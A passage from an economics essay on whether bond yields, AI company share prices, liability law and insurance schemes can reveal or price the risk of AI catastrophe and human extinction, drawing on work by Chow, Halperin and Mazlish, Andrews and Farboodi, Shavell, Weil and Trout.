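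American law has no general ban on disaster contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets, licensed Kalshi in November 2020, and Bürgi and colleagues note that Kalshi has no limit on stakes, unlike earlier American prediction markets. But since the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the commission can ban contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Part of the concern is that somebody might profit by causing the event. Political opposition can also stop markets that the law allows. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned exchange for forecasts about the Middle East that Hanson had helped to design, a day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism.

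Hanson thought his refuge tickets would avoid gambling laws because they are futures on a physical service, like a hotel room booked in advance. A contract on accidental deaths from an AI system isn't obviously on the list of banned subjects, but a contract on a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen clearly is. Such an attack is among the precursors to catastrophe that a public health agency would most like to see priced.

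## What interest rates and AI share prices reveal

A typical contract on Kalshi attracts a few thousand dollars, while private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds in January 2023. That month, three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued in a forum post that the bond market already contains a forecast about AI. Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, has less reason to save. If enough people expected either, they would lend less and long-term real interest rates would rise, even if no exchange listed a contract on extinction.

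### Why opposite futures raise the same rate

The state prices used earlier for a depression make the argument exact. A bond that pays one dollar next year, protected against inflation, pays in every future in which anyone is alive to receive it. Its price is therefore the sum of the state prices of those futures:

$$\frac{1}{1+r} = \beta\,(1-m)\;E\!\left[\frac{u'(c_{\text{next}})}{u'(c_{\text{today}})}\right]$$

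The average $E$ runs over the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose that $u'(c)$ is proportional to $1/c^{\theta}$ and that growth in spending follows a bell curve. The average is then $e^{-\theta g + \frac12\theta^2\sigma^2}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$r \approx \rho + m + \theta g - \tfrac12\,\theta^2\sigma^2$$

- $r$ is the real interest rate.
- $\rho$ is impatience, the return people would want even if they expected no growth and no danger (it equals $-\ln\beta$).
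- $m$ is the chance of human extinction per year.
- $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- $\theta$ is the coefficient of risk aversion, which in this model also measures how much people want to even out their spending over time.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of growth, a measure of how uncertain people are about it.

The last term is negative because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives the same formula but includes the risk of death in $\rho$.

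If $\rho$ = 1%, $\theta$ = 1, $g$ = 2%, $\sigma$ = 2% and there is no danger of extinction, the interest rate is almost exactly 3%. It rises to 6% if people come to expect either a 3% chance of extinction each year or growth that is three percentage points faster. With other values of $\theta$, the two effects differ in size, but both still raise the rate.

| Change in beliefs | Effect on the rate, θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
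|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points more extinction risk per year | +3 points | +3 points | +3 points |
| 3 points more growth per year | +1.5 points | +3 points | +6 points |
| uncertainty $\sigma$ rises from 2% to 20% | −0.5 points | −2 points | −7.9 points |

Someone who starts to take AI seriously may well revise all three beliefs at once. But under the most dramatic hopes, growth would far outweigh the other two. Aligned transformative AI is AI that does what people want and changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which Chow and his co-authors define as making the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. With $\theta$ = 1 and $\rho$ = 1%, certainty of 30% growth would put the real interest rate at 31%. In the data they collected for their post, the rate had never exceeded 5%.

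### Do people save less when they are afraid?

The growth part of the argument has reasonable support. Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with professional growth forecasts in up to 89 countries. In their regressions, an extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real rate about half a point higher (0.53 on average, with estimates from roughly 0.2 to 1). If that number is a fair estimate of $\theta$, a point of extinction risk should raise interest rates about twice as much as a point of growth. But changes in expected growth explain only 1% to 10% of the changes in rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the study still finds that real rates rise with growth, while earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates or cruder measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship.

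The effect of extinction risk is much harder to test, because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed. The best evidence concerns individuals who learn something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results fit the theory, but one person who stops saving has no effect on a country's interest rate, and people who expect to die early usually expect their children to outlive them.

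Nuclear war comes closer to being a shared danger. The economist Joel Slemrod and several co-authors examined whether fear of it was related to saving, using a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, American data spanning the Cold War, and data from 19 rich countries in the 1980s. Chow and his co-authors give contradictory accounts of this research. In their post, they write that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In their 2023 paper, they write that greater fear went with higher saving in the American studies and with lower saving in the comparison across countries.

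The paper's wording is probably a slip, because it cites these studies to support a theory in which fear reduces saving. The title of the article on the 1990 survey, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, is also consistent with the post. The studies found only correlations, so they could not show that fear changed how much people saved. The theory also makes no clear prediction about nuclear war, because many people would survive one, and Chow and colleagues accept that fear of a survivable disaster can increase saving.

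### What the level of rates suggests

To turn beliefs about AI into an interest rate, Chow and his co-authors used a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year until 2036 and 4% a year until 2052. They assumed a 15% chance that this AI would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. They also assumed that growth would stay at 1.8% a year until it arrived. With $\rho$ = 1% and $\theta$ = 1, the 30-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if investors see no chance of such AI.

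| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The assumption about extinction barely changes the interest rate the model predicts. Under Cotra's forecast, the rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. So even a reader who trusted the model completely could learn from interest rates only roughly when investors expect transformative AI, and almost nothing about whether they expect to survive it.

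The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The three economists concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong, and they leaned towards trusting the market. They cited the Challenger and lithium cases as examples of the market's foresight, but these are weak precedents for forecasting something new decades ahead.

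On 31 March 2026 the same rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. Halperin gave this figure in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thought that central banks' fight against inflation probably explained most of the rise since the pandemic, and that borrowing to build data centres was probably pushing rates up too. He read the level as evidence against growth of 10% or 30% a year any time soon, but said that growth of 5%, which would be astounding by American standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates. So investors may expect AI to have a very large effect on the economy without this being visible in bond yields.

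Growth might also fail to raise rates for a reason the model leaves out. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that extra money becomes less useful as people get richer, but the economist Philip Trammell has shown that new kinds of goods can prevent this. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra fifty years of healthy life in 2045 has a strong reason to save, however rich she expects to be. People who care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours would also save as before if everyone became rich together. In both cases extinction risk would still raise rates.

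### The trade for someone who thinks rates are too low

An investor who thinks the bond market has set long-term interest rates too low can borrow long-term government bonds, sell them, and buy them back for less if rates rise. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, and the longest bonds fall most. An inflation-protected payment due in 20 years loses 44% of its value if its yield rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-point rise in long-term rates would take about $1 trillion off the value of US government bonds, so investors who noticed this mistake early could make a great deal of money. They mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said publicly that he made this bet.

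This trade is a better answer to Tyler Cowen's challenge than put options because it doesn't need a crash to make money. Each person who becomes convinced that the end is near and saves less pushes bond prices down a little, so those who sold bonds earlier profit while they can still spend the money.

Limits to arbitrage, the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price, are severe here. Suppose a trader is sure that there is a 10% chance of extinction in the 2030s and that the market has ignored it. She would think a payment due in 30 years is worth 10% less than its price, which means its yield is about 0.35 percentage points too low. But yields move much more than that for other reasons. In 2022 alone, the 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6%, enough to cut the value of such a payment by about 45%. If the rate went back to −0.4%, the payment would gain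 about 81%, and a trader who had sold it short would have to find cash to cover her loss or close her position, even if she was right about AI.

She could also make money even if she were wrong about AI. An inflation-protected payment that was 30 years away at the end of 2022 had lost about 22% of its real value by the end of March 2026. Anyone who sold it at the end of 2022 would have made money, but if Halperin is right about the cause, most of the profit had nothing to do with AI.

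The market might also never correct itself, because an AI could kill everyone before other investors became worried. Chow and his co-authors reply that a trader who stays out for this reason must believe both that the end will come abruptly and that investors will notice nothing beforehand. Their alternative is to borrow money and spend it, which doesn't depend on prices changing. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year expects to repay only $5 of a $10 interest-free loan on average, so she should want to borrow at any rate below 100%. They suggest spending the money on AI safety work. But few people can borrow for decades at close to the government's rate, so most cannot act on a small disagreement with the market.

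### Thirty model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates changed when investors learned something about AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If faster progress means faster growth or greater danger, the formula implies yields should rise around these dates.

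Yields fell instead. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and persisted about six weeks after the release. Yields began to fall two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outsiders often see models early. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and much else happened in those years. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and checked how often those dates produced changes as large. Over the period from three weeks before to three weeks after, they did so about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Over six weeks on either side, they did so about 13% of the time. A test with weaker assumptions about the timing of releases gave 8% and 15%. The evidence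 for a fall is fairly good over the shorter period but only suggestive over the longer one.

Separating good news about AI progress from bad strengthens the evidence. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median predicted date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 of the releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. Random dates showed falls as large less than 1% of the time over the shorter period and 4% of the time over the longer one. Around the other 13, yields did not change reliably in either direction.

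Andrews and Farboodi found an effect in the same direction in an earlier version that covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 releases were a partial test on new data. Yields also fell around good-news releases in 2025. Dropping any one date changes the result little, but dropping some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

Adding the falls together would be a mistake. Thirty permanent declines of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered long-term yields by three points, but the 30-year real rate was more than a point higher in March 2026 than at the end of 2022. Either other factors raised it by about four points, or much of each decline wore off after the six weeks that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

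### Why good news might lower yields

In their simplest model, where one average investor sets all prices, a typical release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year (with $\theta$ = 2) or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by $\theta$. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, so a fall in its probability could be good or bad news.

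Over 30 releases, the second reading adds up to 2.93 percentage points. Investors would have had to start in November 2022 expecting a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or about one in four over a decade, and then lose nearly all of that expectation while AI improved rapidly, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call some of the model's assumptions implausible. They also found that the price of ordinary Treasury bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones due on the same date. A change in the chance of extinction could not cause this by itself, according to the price-ratio result.

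Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has proposed that AI moves wealth away from the people who buy safe bonds. Suppose workers expect AI to reduce their pay while shareholders get richer. If they expect their spending to shrink by 1% a year, the formula with $\rho$ = 1% and $\theta$ = 1 gives them a rate of zero, even if the economy as a whole is growing fast. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

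A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, each household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. The predicted direction of interest rates therefore depends heavily on who gains from AI. Chow and his co-authors had anticipated this issue in their post, arguing that rich investors have more influence on prices and that 30% growth could not happen without benefits throughout the economy.

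Ricardo Caballero's explanation also starts with inequality, but it doesn't require anyone to become poorer. Wealthy households save a larger part of what they gain, so a boom in AI shares increases the savings going into safe assets, and their yields fall.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue instead that faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make American public debt safer and reduce the yield that lenders demand. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this. The price of insurance against an American default mostly did not move with the releases. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around good news. If only government debt had become safer, one might expect the gap between those yields and the government's to widen, but it did not.

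Daniel Björkegren, building on an earlier version of their work, found that yields fell around releases of closed-weight models, which the developer keeps on its own computers, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, so that bond buyers also expect to be richer, or they may think open models are more dangerous. Either belief would raise yields, so we cannot tell from the rise alone which explanation is right.

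### AI shares as insurance

Share prices might seem a more natural place to look for beliefs about AI, but they are harder to interpret. If dividends grow at a steady rate $g$, and we ignore uncertainty, a share is worth about

$$\frac{1}{r-g} = \frac{1}{\rho + m + (\theta - 1)\,g}$$

dollars for each dollar of yearly dividends. Let $\rho$ be 3%, $g$ 2% and $m$ zero. With $\theta$ = 2, the share is worth 20 times its dividend. If expected growth rises by two points, the multiple falls to about 14, because the higher interest rate outweighs the higher dividends. Two points of extinction risk would have exactly the same effect. With $\theta$ = 0.5, faster growth would instead double the multiple, from 50 to 100.

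For AI companies, Chow and colleagues add that a government might seize the profits, or that the company that builds transformative AI might not be publicly listed. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen argues that a high share price could also mean that investors want protection from AI. For example, an office worker who fears that AI will take her job can buy shares in the companies that would profit from replacing her.

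Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI displaces most workers and halves a typical household's spending. With risk aversion of 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to the household if that happens as it is otherwise. Ignoring impatience, the household would pay the following prices.

| Asset | Pays without displacement (90%) | Pays after displacement (10%) | Average payment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
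| Safe bond | $100 | $100 | $100 | $130 |
| Ordinary share | $100 | $50 | $95 | $110 |
| AI share | $100 | $300 | $120 | $210 |

The AI share pays only about a quarter more than the ordinary share on average, but costs nearly twice as much. If the same upheaval doubled the household's spending instead of halving it, the AI share would cost $97.50, even with the same forecast of AI profits. The $210 price therefore reflects the household's pessimism about AI, though an observer could mistake it for optimism.

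The basic mechanism is standard economics, so it does not depend on Chen's mostly AI-written paper or on its Proposition 3, which Chen reports is incorrect. The mechanism may not explain actual AI valuations, because optimism about profits would also make the shares expensive. In the example, fear of displacement raises the prices of both bonds and AI shares. Around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, bond prices rose on good news about AI progress, but there was no consistent response in the S&P 500 or in shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use.

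### What can be identified

Each belief leaves a somewhat different pattern in prices. The table compares AI shares with bonds that pay at the same dates.

| Investors come to expect | Long-term real rate | AI shares relative to bonds |
|---|---|---|
| a higher risk of extinction | rises | no change |
| abundance that makes money useless | rises | no change |
| faster growth that bond buyers share | rises | depends on AI companies' profits |
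| displacement of workers, with gains for AI companies | falls | rise |
| a survivable disaster that also hurts AI companies | falls | fall |

In principle, then, a rise in real rates without a change in relative prices would suggest that investors expect either extinction or extreme abundance. But in practice news about AI changes several of these beliefs at once, and nothing in the table distinguishes extinction from extreme abundance.

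Yields put a rough ceiling on the probability of extinction that investors expect. At a real rate of 2.75%, a dollar of purchasing power in 30 years costs 44 cents today. An investor with no impatience, who expected no growth and no survivable disaster, would pay that price if she thought humanity had a 44% chance of lasting 30 years. Impatience and expected growth would both make her pay less, so an investor who has them and still pays 44 cents must think survival more likely. The typical bond buyer in March 2026 therefore put the chance of extinction within 30 years below about 56%, unless fear of poverty after a survivable disaster was raising the price. The same calculation with the ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 gives a ceiling of about 15% for extinction by the end of 2032.

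Below the ceiling, the extinction risk implied by an interest rate depends on numbers that economists dispute. With $\rho$ = 1%, growth of 1.8% and $\theta$ = 1, a rate of 2.75% allows for no extinction risk. If $\theta$ is 0.53, the average estimate of Chow and his co-authors, it allows for about 0.8% a year, or 21% over 30 years. Bond traders have had no opportunity to learn how much to allow for extinction, although they have had many to learn how growth and inflation affect yields.

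## Harm to others, liability and insurance

Shares in AI developers might be a better source of knowledge about the dangers of AI than bonds, since people who trade the shares have a reason to study the companies. Until recently this was hard to test, because Google's shares mostly reflect its other businesses and the specialist developers were private or part of a larger group. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, they closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

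Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors still reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer (Bloomberg Law, *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*).

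These investors may have disbelieved the warning, or believed it and bought anyway. The share price could be much the same in either case, because it depends on what shareholders gain or lose, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

### What shareholders stand to lose

A developer's share price, like the dam company's in the first section, reflects lost customers, fines and damages, but it reflects strangers' deaths only to the extent that the company has to pay for them.

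Hayek knew that prices leave out some harm to third parties. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that competition and private property work well only if owners pay for the damage their property does to others. He thought no law could make owners pay for the damage from deforestation, some farming methods, or factory smoke and noise, and that such cases need a substitute for the price mechanism. He added that this was no reason to suppress competition where it could work.

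An advance in AI can increase both the danger to the public and the developer's share price. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that Anthropic's value depends on the continued spread of a technology that its own developers say could cause worldwide harm. If a new model turns out far more capable than expected, shareholders will probably gain, as Lithium Corporation's did in March 1954, whatever the effect on everyone else.

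Many of Anthropic's shareholders also own shares in banks, airlines and power companies, which an AI disaster would damage. As a group, they therefore have some reason to want Anthropic to be careful. But their other holdings don't change what an Anthropic share pays, and shareholders have little power to make the company careful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

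### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused. Most of a large enough disaster would still stay out of the price, because the company would run out of money. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could owe, so the part that exceeds its assets does not deter it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If an accident has probability $p$ and does harm $H$, and the firm has assets $A$, then

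$$\text{firm's expected loss} = p\,\min(A, H), \qquad \text{society's expected loss} = p\,H$$

The two are equal as long as the firm can pay. Once the harm exceeds its assets, the firm's expected loss stops growing.

The table assumes a firm worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation that Bloomberg reported OpenAI was seeking in September 2026. (Two investors gave the figure as $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, and OpenAI settled for $1.25 trillion in November.) The table also assumes that each disaster has a 1% chance of happening and counts each death at $1 million, which is deliberately low, since American government agencies typically use more than $10 million.

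| Deaths | Harm | Firm's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 million | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 100 million | $100 trillion | $14 billion | $1 trillion |
| 8 billion | $8,000 trillion | $14 billion | $80 trillion |

Society's expected loss from extinction is about two-thirds of annual world output. The firm's loss reaches its maximum at 1.4 million deaths, so it has no financial reason to prevent deaths beyond that number.

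This affects how much care the firm takes. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. The firm should be willing to spend up to $1.4 billion on it, though it would be worth $8 trillion to society. If the measure required a delay that cost $20 billion in profits, a firm that cared only about money would refuse. Shavell also showed that judgment-proof firms do too much of the dangerous activity and have little reason to insure themselves fully, because they would be paying to cover harm that they could otherwise leave to the victims.

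Even $14 billion is probably too high. A company's market value consists mostly of expected profits, which would vanish in a disaster it caused. According to thezvi, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so victims would have to compete with its suppliers for the money. The price-ratio result also implies that a danger of extinction would not lower the shares relative to bonds.

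If a disaster would ruin a firm but leave markets working, a 1% chance of it should take about 1% off the firm's share price. But Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, and shortly before the sale investors were discussing a value of only $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. A 1% effect would be very hard to find among movements of that size.

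The people who run AI companies would also die in a human extinction, which presumably gives them a reason to be careful. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that this restrains them less than one might hope. A manager might think there is a 1% chance that her company's model would cause extinction. If she values humanity's future ten times as much as her career, the expected loss from going ahead is equivalent to a tenth of her career. Calling off the project might well set her career back by more than that. If she also expects a rival to release a similar model anyway, her own restraint achieves even less.

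### Why safety has too few buyers

Even someone who admires markets can share this worry. If a bakery is noisy, the neighbours can bargain with the baker or move. If its smoke covers a whole city, too many people are affected to bargain, but the city government can act, and governments in rich countries have cleaned up much of their air. If the smoke covers the world, governments have to cooperate, which they do badly. If the damage also comes decades later, politicians have little to gain from preventing it. AI combines all of these difficulties, and people also disagree about whether it is harmful at all.

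Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Similarly, an engineer who resigns in protest makes a difference only to the extent that she was better than her replacement. Companies could all keep racing even if each were willing to give up profits for a safer industry. Anthropic's position looks consistent with this. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry, but thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors.

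One remedy is to let AI companies agree among themselves to go slower, an idea that would alarm most economists. Competition law normally forbids such agreements because they raise prices and hold back innovation. In this case the agreement would be meant to hold back innovation, though the companies might also use it to entrench their power.

Safety is also a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they have paid. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, applies this to human survival in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). If one country reduces the risk of extinction, every other country is safer too, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. At $1 million a life, a measure that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $8 billion to the world. A government that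 counted only Australia's population of about 27 million would pay at most $27 million for it.

Leigh's larger claim is that the people who would lose most from extinction do not exist yet, so they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue, or pay anyone to protect them. Market prices do sometimes give people a reason to protect the future. A homeowner who plans to sell this year will still mend a roof that would otherwise leak in ten years, because buyers would notice and offer less. This works because one person owns the house and can sell it, but nobody owns humanity's future, so no seller loses money today by putting it at risk.

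Some philosophers hold that nobody is harmed by never being born, in which case extinction wrongs only those alive at the time. Even on that view, there is a case for spending more on safety. Leigh cites work by the economist Charles Jones, whose baseline model justifies spending more than 8% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk even if people care only about themselves. Because safety is a public good, actual spending would still fall far below that if only living people counted.

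### Making developers pay

The usual economic remedy for harm to others is to make whoever causes it pay. Hayek would have liked that liability doesn't require the court to know in advance how to make an AI system safe. The court only has to assess the damage afterwards, and the prospect of paying for it gives the developer a reason to use whatever its engineers know.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) describes a trade-off between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risk, while regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions may hold for developers of advanced AI, who probably know things about their systems that no regulator does and could not pay for the worst harm those systems might do.

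Courts also usually act only after somebody has been hurt. Some advocacy groups want them to act sooner and, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a more systematic way to bring uninsurable harm into court in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a small accident of a kind that could have become a catastrophe, he would have it pay punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, to reflect the catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose a developer has a chance $q$ of such a near miss and a chance $p$ of an uninsurable disaster that does harm $H$. To make it face the full expected cost, the extra damages after a near miss would have to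 be

$$F = \frac{p\,H}{q}$$

Let $q$ be 10% and $H$ be the $8,000 trillion loss from human extinction. If $p$ is one in a million, the extra damages are $80 billion, which a very large company could pay. If $p$ is 1%, they are $800 trillion. A firm worth $1.4 trillion could pay the full amount only if the chance of extinction was below about one in 57,000. Weil's scheme could therefore work quite well for developers that are already fairly safe, but the most dangerous ones would again be judgment-proof.

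The court also has to estimate $p/q$, or how often an accident of this kind gets out of control. Bets on precursor events leave essentially the same fraction unknown, and a jury has no better way to find it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to vary widely from case to case. He thinks developers might see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety research. He also suggests that the scheme might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and doubts that American courts could adopt it without a major change in the law of damages.

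### How an underwriter sets a premium

Insurance might help with both problems. An insurer can have more money than the company it insures, and it has to estimate the risk before anything goes wrong. The premium would then put a price on the danger, and the company would pay it before any catastrophe.

For a familiar hazard, the underwriter (the person who decides whether to insure a risk and at what price) starts with past claims. Leigh puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300. If the average claim is $60,000, each house costs the insurer an average of $200 a year. The underwriter then adjusts this figure for what an inspector finds, such as old wiring or a sprinkler, and uses engineering models where claims are scarce. Finally, she adds something for expenses and for the capital the insurer keeps in case of a bad year.

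The last item is small for house fires because they are mostly independent. An insurer with 10,000 houses expects about 33 fires a year and will rarely have more than 50. The item becomes very large if a single event would destroy all the houses. The table compares the two cases, leaving out expenses and assuming investors want 8% a year for putting their money at risk.

| | Separate fires | One fire that burns every house |
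|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given house burns in a year | 1 in 300 | 1 in 300 |
| Average claims per year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Capital needed for a bad year | about $1 million | about $600 million |
| Yearly premium per house | about $208 | about $5,000 |

Each house is as likely to burn in the second case as in the first, but the premium is 24 times as high, and nearly all of it pays for capital. Anyone who treated that premium as a measure of danger would overestimate it by much more than with the catastrophe bonds described earlier.

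AI losses could easily be correlated, because thousands of businesses use the same few models and one flaw might affect them all in the same week. Past claims don't help insurers much in setting premiums. Suppose five large developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. If the risk had been constant, those twenty company-years would be compatible with any yearly chance of catastrophe per company from zero to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An underwriter with only this record could defend any premium from nothing to about $140 million a year for a billion dollars of cover. The risk has also not been constant, since the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022.

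### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers had no large American reactor accidents to learn from and would cover only $60 million per plant, and manufacturers were unwilling to risk liability beyond that. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the private insurance, provided up to $500 million in additional government protection, and capped liability at the combined total.

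Congress later replaced the government's protection for large reactors with a pool. Operators now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond this, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, around ten times the American pool.

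The act made money available for victims, but its prices revealed very little about risk. Trout points out that the government charged each plant a fixed rate on its maximum power output. The standard rate was $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat, so a typical large reactor of three million kilowatts paid $90,000 a year. A plant with cracked pipes paid the same as a well-run plant of equal size. An operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller reactor.

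The pool probably did more to encourage the use of knowledge. Every operator may have to pay for its competitors' accidents, so it has a reason to find out how carefully they work, and its engineers are qualified to judge. In a similar pool among AI companies, rivals who understand the technology would pay part of the cost of one developer's accident. The pool would still cover only as much as its members could pay.

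### Charging for the risk itself

Trout's own proposal is a compulsory government programme for anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Before each training run, the developer would pay a fee based on the size of the run, the estimated chance of various disasters, and the harm a government agency expected from each. In return, the government would promise to cover the damage. After extinction, neither the government nor companies could pay, so for that risk the fee amounts to a tax.

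The difficult part is the estimated chance. An agency that worked it out alone would know less than the companies, so Trout would survey experts in and out of government, including the developers' own. To reward honest answers he uses a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it proves more common than people predicted:

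$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{actual share giving this answer}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

Suppose the question is whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a given disaster. If 30% of respondents say yes, but respondents had predicted that 20% would, each yes scores 0.41 and each no scores −0.13. Respondents can expect to score higher by answering honestly, because people who have seen worrying evidence tend to assume that others have seen it too, and so expect the rest to underestimate how many people will say yes. This holds only if most of the others are honest too.

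Under the scheme, a developer could report how dangerous its model is without revealing the technical secrets behind that judgement, just as the canning firm in Hayek's tin market learned that tin was scarce without learning why.

But developers also pay the fee, which gives them a reason to understate the danger. Trout would either make the rewards for honesty very large or leave a developer's answers out when setting its own fee. The second option leaves each company free to exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber the developers, so that respondents can expect most of the others to be honest. But these experts haven't seen the test logs, and the more of them there are, the less the developers' private knowledge affects the average.

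The fee could also be too large for any company to pay. For a training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone, it would be $80 trillion. A firm worth $1.4 trillion could pay the full fee only if the chance was below about one in 5,700. For anything more dangerous, the full fee would in effect be a ban. That may be the right result, but it means that survey results would determine which models people could build.

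Trout would spend some of the money on safety research that the developers choose. Under a rule called quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four companies give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million, but if a single company gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The rule rewards research that helps several companies, because each would otherwise wait for the others to fund it.

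### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

An underwriter with no past claims to work from can do more if somebody first describes what might go wrong. American insurers already work this way for terrorism. In 2024 the Treasury asked them to suppose that a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a large quantity of radioactive caesium went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing to the northeast. They had to estimate what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

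Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this regularly for AI. One team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and underwriters would then estimate how likely each was and what it would cost. The two groups would work independently and repeat the process, so that disasters nobody had thought of gradually moved onto the list. In the simple insurance model that the proposal starts from, disasters arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, each with a loss $Z$, and the expected loss is

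$$\lambda \times E[Z]$$

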